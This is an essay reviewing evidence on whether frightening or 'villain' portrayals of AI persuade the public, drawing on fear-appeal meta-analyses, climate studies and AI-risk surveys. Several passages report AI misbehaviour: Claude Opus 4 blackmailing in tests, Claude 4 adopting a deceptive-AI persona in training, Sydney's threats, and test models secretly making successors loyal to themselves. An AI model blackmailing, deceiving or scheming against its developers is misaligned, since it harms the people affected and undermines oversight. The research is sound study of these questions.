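Some advocates want to alarm the public because alarm draws attention to AI. Officials and voters can follow only a few issues at once, and they pay less attention to forecasts about future machines than to this week's news. A frightening incident puts AI in the news. These advocates argue that if somebody is then ready with a good explanation, some of the people paying attention will come to support precautions.

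Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who has studied cognitive biases, made this case in *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, soon after the Sydney episode. He wrote that he was looking forward to the next public scares, though he was not asking anyone to become a fear-monger. He had noticed two sceptics changing their minds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, still doubted that language models were intelligent, but he worried more after OpenAI and Microsoft rushed to release theirs and pushed Google to do the same. Russ Roberts, who hosts the economics podcast EconTalk, seemed "pretty much won over" after a conversation with Erik Hoel.

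Both cases can be explained without assuming bad intent. Marcus was reacting to what companies had done. Hoel had told his own readers that panic was necessary, but Herd describes his manner on the podcast as "sensible, gentle". Two sceptics are very little evidence, and Herd says he did not review the subject systematically.

The last premise, that attention turns into support, is the weak one. Herd himself cites climate change as a warning, because by his account about half the American public became more sceptical as the evidence grew stronger. He is unsure why, but suspects that people reason their way towards whatever their friends believe. Opinions about AI did not yet follow party lines, and he feared that overconfident advocates would change that. He thought that a listener who hears that doom is 99% certain will decide the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions behind the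 number.

Polarisation would particularly harm a plan like MIRI's, as a commenter on its strategy pointed out. If a worldwide shutdown needs every capable country to take part, its chances depend far more on the least worried government than on the average level of worry. A campaign could therefore frighten more people overall and still make a shutdown less likely by hardening opposition in one country.

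*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that society is not prepared to make full use of AI scares, even ones that everyone notices. When an AI does something nobody asked for, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and nobody works out exactly what went wrong.

### Early warning

The precedent argument for unplugging Sydney assumes that small failures share causes with large ones, that each failure without consequences makes the next easier to accept, and that objecting early has few downsides.

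The Challenger disaster shows why a clean safety record is poor reassurance. According to an account on the OECD's AI policy site, the physicist Richard Feynman told the official inquiry that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. The whole programme lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's twenty-fifth flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or about 79%, if the engineers were right, and over 99.9% if the managers were. The safe flights were therefore very weak evidence of which group was right, and the damaged seals were much better evidence.

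In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) describes the security researcher Johann Rehberger's version of this argument. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. No such attack had yet caused a headline-grabbing financial loss, and Willison wondered whether anyone would care until one did. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026) applies the comparison to company promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define a stricter tier of safeguards before training models that needed the tier below. According to the article, Claude Opus 4 reached the lower tier in May 2025, and Anthropic had still not defined the higher one in April 2026.

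The first premise needs checking case by case. The seals that eroded on earlier shuttle flights were the same kind that failed on Challenger, but nobody has shown that a chatbot's angry outburst about the date has the same cause as a catastrophic loss of control. The 2026 break-ins fit the argument much better, because models that keep pursuing a task through real companies' systems could do more damage just by becoming more capable. Objecting can also backfire if people come to regard the objections as false alarms.

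This argument depends on describing the fault accurately. A NASA engineer had to report that a seal had eroded, and calling the seal treacherous would not have helped anyone fix it.

### Pressure

The last argument is that appeals to conscience will fail because AI companies expect a rival to overtake them if they slow down, and they pay their employees very well to carry on. On this view, public alarm can change the incentives by giving governments a reason to intervene and by making the work less respectable. Soares illustrates the competitive pressure with an imagined developer who says nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but who races anyway because he believes the next company would do it worse.

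One commenter on his post wanted to go further and stigmatise AI developers, arguing that it is easier to pass moral judgement on people than on market forces. In the commenter's view, advocates who call the industry a threat to every child alive but stay friendly with its staff don't sound serious, just as a parent wouldn't if they said somebody was endangering their children but refused to denounce that person. The commenter wanted advocates to call AI developers evil and shun them, and later offer redemption to those who leave and expose what they saw. When others objected that this would polarise people, the commenter said that was the point, because ten years of friendly dialogue had not slowed anything down.

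Several people who shared the alarm rejected stigma as a method. One was willing to call the work evil but not everybody who does it, because a person who is told "you are evil" cannot easily change sides. Another noted that someone who wrongly calls a person evil cannot just apologise afterwards. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people the stigma was meant to deter, replied that it made him less willing to talk to people who held such views. That is only one reaction, and shame might still discourage students from applying for such jobs, but the commenter offered no evidence that it would.

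Some advocates want to alarm the public so that it will put pressure on particular people. Of the reasons for raising alarm, this one gives advocates the least reason to portray AI as villainous, because doing so gives the audience something else to be angry with.

### When a frightening truth misleads

Deception matters to one step in the argument that AI is dangerous. Developers can't rely on testing each system and fixing what they find if a system can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Advocates who fear this need the word "deceptive", or something equivalent, to state their concern candidly. They need it only in the sense of misleading behaviour that serves a goal, without any claim about the machine's character.

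Honest advocates can still mislead people. An audience that hears about Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate but not the test's design will probably conclude that the model would often blackmail people at work. Quotations can mislead in the same way. In his essay on Sydney, Hoel reports that the chatbot, asked which video game character it related to most, chose the evil AI from *Portal*. The answer sounds like a confession, but Sydney was asked to choose a fictional character, and the most famous AI in video games is murderous.

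An advocate who expects extinction might reply that a false impression is a small price for survival. The trouble is what this does to the warning. How far an alarm should change a listener's mind depends on the ratio

*P*(alarm | danger is real) / *P*(alarm | danger is not real).

If advocates choose their words for effect and would sound equally alarmed whether or not the danger were real, their alarm tells the listener almost nothing about the danger. This is a reason, besides honesty, for MIRI's rule of hiring only writers who can restrict themselves to valid arguments.

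A reasonable standard is that speakers should disclose any fact that would change the audience's conclusion. For the blackmail result, adding "in a test designed to leave it little choice" is enough. The same standard applies to true statements that reassure people. A lobbyist who believes AI may kill everyone but tells a senator only that companies should manage some unlikely "tail risks" also leaves a false impression.

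### Does naming an enemy make one?

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, thinks some activists are making AI more dangerous by encouraging people to see each other as enemies. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (Critch, 2026) describes how promoting enmity can lead to conflict, and then to catastrophe. If Alice announces that the leaders of two hostile groups want to destroy each other, she may be right, but each leader who believes her has less reason to look for a settlement, so her announcement helps make the claim true.

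Critch illustrates the extreme case with utility, a number for how good an outcome is for somebody. If Alice decides that Bob's utility is always the negative of hers,

*U*<sub>Bob</sub> = −*U*<sub>Alice</sub>,

then anything that helps him must hurt her equally, and no deal can benefit both. Parties to an ordinary conflict can still bargain. Critch therefore asks even truthful speakers to consider how often, how loudly and to whom they say such things. This is an old concern of his. The title of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* already called for "less vilification of OpenAI".

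Critch's public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts they would. He was also surprised that nobody in the top replies asked whether it was wise to set military leaders against AI developers.

One answer from commenters was that a group is worse off if it doesn't know that another group already treats it as an enemy. On this reading, Yudkowsky was warning political leaders in general about people who already saw them as obstacles, which he could hardly do without mentioning their hostility. Critch agreed that such warnings can help, but thought this one was stirring up hostility in both camps, since Yudkowsky had been promoting enmity towards Hegseth as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

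The other answer, about truth, came from a commenter who believed that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were more than ordinary rivals. The commenter pointed out that some plans for governing AI assume that their companies will cooperate. If tact keeps people from discussing the feud, policymakers will rely on cooperation that won't happen.

Both answers support telling people about hostile acts and interests, but they give less support to claims about someone's character. "This company is building something that could kill you, and it is fighting the rules that would stop it" gives a listener enough reason to act. Adding "Its leaders despise you" implies that bargaining is hopeless, which needs separate evidence. One participant added that people who hear that they are evil may start to act that way. Nobody in the exchange had measurements, and Critch admits that it is hard to judge how much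 enmity a statement creates, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh it.

### Can descriptions of treacherous AI come true?

Critch calls a claim that helps make itself true "a kind of hyperstition". Language models may be susceptible to an unusually direct version, because they learn from text and some of that text is about AI. A model prompted as an AI assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do. If most of the AIs in its training text betray their makers, it may predict betrayal and then produce it.

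Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with material about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted.

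The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to its developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, which tested whether any effect spread to new situations.

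| Training text | Harmful choice, article questions | Harmful choice, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while bad examples had a small effect that did not. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could partly reflect more random answers rather than a tendency to choose treacherous ones. The filtered model better supports the worry, but the filter removed neutral as well as sinister discussion of AI, so the result does not isolate the effect of frightening descriptions.

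Companies train their models further before release. When Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, although adding the bad examples late in training caused a lasting increase in harmful choices. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs still did better than the ordinary one after the further training. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose harmful actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. All four models were far weaker than current commercial ones, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs. The test also only required picking one of two answers, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

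There is also some evidence from commercial models. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Claude 4, during training, sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, and Anthropic had to train this out. The cause was probably that its training data included transcripts from that research, not campaigners' rhetoric.

In May 2026 Anthropic extended the explanation to the blackmail tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that the company's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The company went further on social media, saying it believed the original source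 of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner (2026) reported the claim under the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*.

The experiment does not establish that cause. Good stories might correct behaviour that had another source, such as the many stories in which humans blackmail each other, or a scenario that made the expected plot obvious. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* raises both possibilities, and objects that the theory conveniently shifts responsibility from AI companies to their critics. A company that trains a dangerous system on frightening stories still chose the stories and built the system. Some commenters defended Anthropic's evidence as useful though inconclusive, and one agreed that filtering the data would be the company's job.

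Advocates have little reason to keep quiet for fear that writing about misalignment will cause it. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean", and the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests the effect is small. Their bad examples came to more than five billion tokens, roughly a million essays of four thousand words each, and moved the score by six points. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, also argued that later training matters far more than anything a model reads beforehand. That fits the results for the bad examples when the researchers added them throughout training, but not the lasting effect of the good ones. Many of the good examples also discussed treachery, describing an AI that considered it and rejected it.

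## When does fear persuade people?

Advocates who try to alarm the public expect frightened people to do something useful, such as supporting a law. Psychologists have tested that expectation since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings. Their main finding is that the effect of fear depends on whether people think they can do anything about the threat. Their experiments can't settle whether describing AI as deceptive helps, because health threats such as cigarettes and tumours have no character to attack.

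### Two judgements about a threat

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992. It is one of the most widely applied theories of fear appeals, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories meant to discourage heavy drinking. In the model, people who receive a frightening message make two judgements, one after the other.

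Suppose a gardener picks up a leaflet about tetanus. The gardener first judges the threat, both its severity (how bad tetanus would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely they are to catch it). Someone who thinks the disease is mild, or that only farmers get it, feels little fear and ignores the leaflet.

A frightened gardener then judges efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, here that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take the action, perhaps because the clinic is nearby and the injection is quick.

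If both beliefs are strong, the gardener tries to control the danger and gets vaccinated. If either is weak, the gardener is still afraid but has no way to remove the cause, so he or she tries to control the fear instead. People do this by putting the subject out of mind, deciding the warning is exaggerated, or getting angry with whoever issued it.

*Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described these reactions in 1953, long before Witte, as inattention, aggression towards the communicator and defensive avoidance. Early theorists inferred that persuasion rises as a message becomes more frightening and then falls once it becomes too frightening. In Witte's model, the turning point depends on whether people see a way to avoid the danger, so a terrifying message can succeed if they do and a milder one can fail if they don't.

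Researchers who use the model carelessly can make it fit whatever an audience does, by saying that people who acted were controlling the danger and people who did nothing were controlling their fear. To test the model properly, researchers have to set efficacy in advance, by giving some people a message that offers a convincing remedy and others the same message without one.

### How much fear changes minds

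Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written *d*:

*d* = (average of the group that saw the fear appeal − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely people within a group differ. Suppose people rate their intention to get vaccinated from 0 to 100, and the comparison group has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If *d* is 0.29, the group that saw the fear appeal averages 50 + 0.29 × 20, or 55.8. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the message has moved an average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 61st.

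The average effect of 0.29 comes from *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues that pooled results from 248 samples with 27,372 participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.35, so fear appeals in these experiments almost certainly worked to some degree.

The team's own conversion formula turns a *d* of 0.29 into odds about 1.7 times as high for a yes-or-no decision. If 20% of people would get vaccinated without a fear appeal, about 30% would with one. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". The average effect is too small for that, because multiplying the odds by 1.7 never doubles a probability. She also called the effect small and said fear was no "panacea", which fits the numbers better.

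Frightening people is much easier than persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked participants how afraid they felt, the messages raised fear by a full standard deviation but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations. Road safety research shows the same gap. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening messages greatly increased fear, while Tannenbaum and colleagues put the persuasive effect of driving messages at 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A speaker who sees that a talk has frightened the audience therefore knows little about whether it persuaded anyone.

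Raising fear beyond a moderate level doesn't seem to help much either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05), though the confidence interval was wide enough to include a modest difference in either direction.

### With and without a remedy

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen pooled earlier experiments to test her model. Consistent with the model, they found that strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness.

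*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) applied stricter criteria than earlier reviews. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, which left six studies. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31) but had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy had a large effect (*d* = 0.71), but only on people who faced a high threat. One of the three researchers wrote on the website Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviews had included too many studies that frightened people without strengthening their confidence that they could remove the threat. In his view, such studies could not show whether fear can be effective.

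Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that efficacy mattered, but in their data fear worked without it. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, and those without one averaged 0.21.

Their analysis counted a message as an efficacy statement whether it told people that the recommended action works or that they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with the reassurance, 0.31 without), but this finding is shaky because only one of the 84 manuscripts had varied self-efficacy on its own. Bigsby and Albarracín firmly advise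 campaigners always to explain that the recommended action works.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcomes | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | 0.31 | No reliable effect |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions and behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 |

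The last two rows show similar results partly because Bigsby and Albarracín reused more than half of the earlier sample. Albarracín also worked on both projects.

### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers agree that fear persuades better when the message also offers a remedy, but they disagree about fear without one. Peters and colleagues think it is useless or counterproductive, while Tannenbaum and colleagues think it still helps a little.

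Much of the difference comes from which experiments each review included. Peters and colleagues used studies in which the same researchers had varied both threat and efficacy, so nothing else should differ between the groups. Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly compared messages from different studies, and a message with an efficacy statement may also differ from one without it in topic, audience or quality. But the stricter rule left Peters and colleagues with only six studies, and many fear experiments have far fewer than the 360 or so people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21.

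Two experiments in the larger collection show how erratic the results of small studies can be. In one, by Smalec and Klingle, frightening messages about bulimia increased help-seeking when they described getting help as easy (*d* = 1.40) and reduced it when they described getting help as difficult (*d* = −0.60). Witte's model predicts exactly this pattern, but each figure is based on 22 people. In the other, by Wurtele and Maddux, a frightening message about exercise worked very well with no efficacy statement (*d* = 1.42) and did not work when it told women they could exercise (*d* = −0.11). This is the opposite of what the model predicts, and each figure is based on 40 people.

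The two analyses also measured different outcomes. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged it with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal.

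The two sides also define "backfire" differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for any category of message that, on average, had the opposite of its intended effect, and found none that reliably did. That average could hide a message that backfired with a third of its audience but persuaded enough of the rest. It could also miss people who stopped listening and kept their existing attitudes. Witte and Allen counted that kind of avoidance as a separate outcome.

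The argument resumed when Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that fear changes behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists the published replies from seven groups of researchers. By the end, according to Kok's team, nobody disputed that frightening people who feel unable to act has small effects at best.

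### Frightening messages about the climate

Climate messages are a better guide to messages about AI than most health campaigns are, because no one can address climate change or the risks of AI alone, whereas one person can get a tetanus vaccine.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison, in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Everyone then reported their climate beliefs, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share climate information on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

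The frightening messages were most effective at increasing people's willingness to share, which rose by 12.1%, and they had some effect even on climate sceptics. They lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, though not on average. They also reduced the number of trees people planted.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloomy messages may have made planting a few trees seem futile. That would fit Witte's model, but it is at least as plausible that participants ran out of patience, because the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. One of them asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future. It raised policy support more than any other exercise, by 2.6 points out of 100, and there is no obvious reason why it should have caused despair. However, the researchers still found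 some negative effects after adjusting for how long the exercises took.

The drop in policy support among doubters matters more for advocates, who have the support of people who are already convinced. That result is less certain, though, because the researchers estimated most participants' prior beliefs statistically instead of measuring them. Doubters were also a small minority, since average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100.

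Advocates who judged the messages by how widely people would share them would have picked the frightening ones and missed their weaker results on other measures. Asking experts would not have helped, since in a linked study neither academics nor the general public could accurately predict how the exercises would affect tree planting.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of climate messages, found that showing people their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations promote footprint calculators. Telling people how much they contribute to a problem does not necessarily convince them that their efforts would help solve it.

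### Do people look away from death?

Warnings about extinction include the listener's own death, which poses a particular problem for persuasion, according to a psychological theory called terror management theory. It holds that people manage their fear of death by protecting their self-esteem. When reminded of death, they first try to dismiss the thought, for instance by disputing the message. Later, they put more effort into whatever makes them feel valuable.

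Advocates may be tempted to use the theory to conclude that an unmoved audience is in denial. They could then treat every objection as a symptom of denial. Nate Soares suggests that a listener who stays calm either disagrees or has missed the point. These explanations are simpler and easier to check.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory and found support for none of them. The theory predicts that mentioning death weakens a message that asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. The averages pointed that way, at −0.11 for messages that mentioned death and 0.48 for those that didn't, but the second figure came from only six samples and the confidence intervals overlapped. The theory also predicts that messages about death work better after a delay, once the urge to dismiss them has faded. The averages leaned in that direction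 too, but the difference wasn't clear. The test was crude because the researchers recorded only whether a message used the word "death", and a warning about a deadly disease can bring death to mind without it.

Other research on the theory gives little reason to rely on it. In a 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference than other students for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, repeated the experiment at 17 laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory objected that the project had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. Even if thoughts of death do make people defend their country, that would not show that they make people reject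 a warning about AI.

### From vaccines to AI policy

Efficacy is the biggest obstacle to applying these findings to AI. A letter to a legislator makes its writer safer only if enough other people write, the legislature acts, the law works and other countries do something similar. A listener who thinks each step has a 50% chance if the previous ones happen would estimate the chance of success at about 6%, before considering how much difference one letter makes. The public's low confidence in political parties on AI makes the first steps look harder.

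There is little evidence on other collective problems, and it is not very encouraging. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for environmental messages, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics together, but with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Each estimate is based on at most 13 samples, and about 80% of the messages in the newer review concerned health.

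AI advocates have some advantages when they use fear. They often want people to support a policy, and telling a pollster that AI needs stricter laws takes no skill or effort. Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions (*d* = 0.43) than for repeated ones (*d* = 0.21), so fear may be better at getting signatures on a petition than at sustaining a movement.

Novelty might also help. In an experiment by Smart and Fejer (1974), frightening messages had a very large effect on intentions to use a fictitious drug (*d* = 1.66) and almost none on intentions to use marijuana, whether or not people already used it. Fear may persuade people more easily when they have no settled view. But someone who uses a chatbot every day can compare the warning with their own experience.

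The people in these experiments were also an unusual audience. The samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected had an average age of 23, and more than half consisted of university students. Participants had volunteered for a study, so they could not scroll past a message they disliked as easily as voters can.

The findings suggest how advocates could use fear more effectively. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only how terrible a harm would be had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did have one. Extinction is already as severe as a threat can be, so describing it more luridly adds little. A listener who thinks it will never happen needs reasons to believe that it could, and then a remedy.

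Portraying AI as a villain could make it harder to convince people that action would work. If a machine can deceive its makers and outwit anyone who tries to stop it, a frightened listener may wonder what a new law would achieve. Advocates can answer that governments should act before anyone builds such a machine, as MIRI proposes, but the message has to include that answer. None of the health or climate experiments varied the character of the threat, so only experiments on AI messages can show whether portraying AI as a villain makes them more or less persuasive.

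## Do frightening messages about AI change what people think?

Several researchers have tested warnings about AI directly, so advocates don't have to rely only on studies of warnings about tetanus and climate change. People who read or watch such a warning usually rate AI as more dangerous a few minutes later. Their support for regulation seems to change less, and none of these studies checked whether the new opinion lasted. No published experiment seems to compare messages that describe the same danger but differ in whether they call the AI deceptive or unstable, so we can't yet tell whether this language works.

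### Before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about extinction risks, ran an early study in December 2022. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes its ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch people. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about AI causing human extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also listed three events that might cause extinction, and 40% of them added AI to the list or ranked it higher the second time.

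The list is an easy measure to move, since somebody who has just watched a video about asteroids will probably think of asteroids. The scoring also favoured success. It counted a higher answer as increased awareness and a lower one as no effect, so people who answered at random would have seemed to learn something. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem, but it has another. Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find, and there was no group that read about something else. With such a group, the calculation would be

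effect = (change among people who saw the warning) − (change among people who did not).

Georgiadis measured only the first term. One reader of the study said that people recruited through Prolific, the survey platform she used, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven news items. In Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, average concern rose after every item, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's alarming article in TIME raised their estimates of the probability of extinction by 11 percentage points, the largest change in the study. But their concern rose by 1.3 points, slightly less than among people who saw the items from The Economist and CNN. Only 50 people saw each item, which is too few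 to rank the items by these numbers. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, chance alone would often produce gaps of four points between two items.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a rough poll of about 570 people over four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would make humanity extinct or largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a new estimate. In the main round, 65% kept their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

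One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising people's estimates, and people rated the decoy the third most compelling. Some of the 1.3 points may therefore have nothing to do with what the arguments said. The researchers call the poll "small and scrappy", and short written arguments may be weaker than a news video. Still, the decoy's effect is a reason to read the Observatory's results more cautiously.

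### The Harvard audience

The survey of Nate Soares's audience at Harvard used the same design, but the message was longer and more demanding. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

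The change in the median makes the shift look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis used the middle of each range, so the median rises by 20 points when the middle person moves up one option. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

People who were new to the subject moved most:

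| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this if the arguments themselves caused some of the change in opinion, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But the fall among experts comes from two people, and the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who found the talk surprising may have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand.

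The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke they put the risk at about 50%. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered a similar question with 5%. About half of the audience did not complete both surveys. The rest answered while Soares's case was fresh and may have felt some pressure to agree with it. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure, but without a control group they could not estimate how much of the change came from either.

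People at the Harvard event changed their minds after hearing the other side. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates tended to rise. At Harvard, Soares was there to answer objections, which a leaflet can't do. This difference may matter a good deal for advocates, but the two audiences were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

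### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study called *Effective AI Outreach*. In it, 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. He then asked, "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", and 79% said they were more concerned. About as many said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole exercise, and Wilson concluded that influencing opinion is "highly tractable".

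His question requires people to remember how concerned they were before, compare that with how concerned they are now, and decide whether the text caused the difference. Most people can't do this reliably, and a polite person who has just read a warning will tend to say that it had some effect. The answer options also favour that response, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". In the AI Impacts poll, where people gave an estimate before and after, only 20% raised theirs. The texts and questions were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the gap between 79% and 20% is large enough to cast doubt on the 79%.

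Assigning people at random to read the warning or not avoids the problem, because everyone can answer the same question, "How concerned are you?", without needing to know why they feel as they do. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. Wilson did assign his four texts at random, so he could have learned which worked best, but the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. He also reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a statistic called Cohen's *f*. In this analysis, *f* measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would have been zero even if all four had frightened everyone equally.

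His appendix contains a small clue about villain language. Two of the four texts quote Sydney's threats to Seth Lazar. One, a story about people gradually losing control of AI, had the highest average score. The other, an explanation of why AI systems take their goals literally, had the lowest score for concern. Since both texts quote the threats, the threats don't explain why the story scored higher, and the difference may be due to chance.

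### Do doomsday stories crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in all, far more than any of the studies above. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

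In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious each would be.

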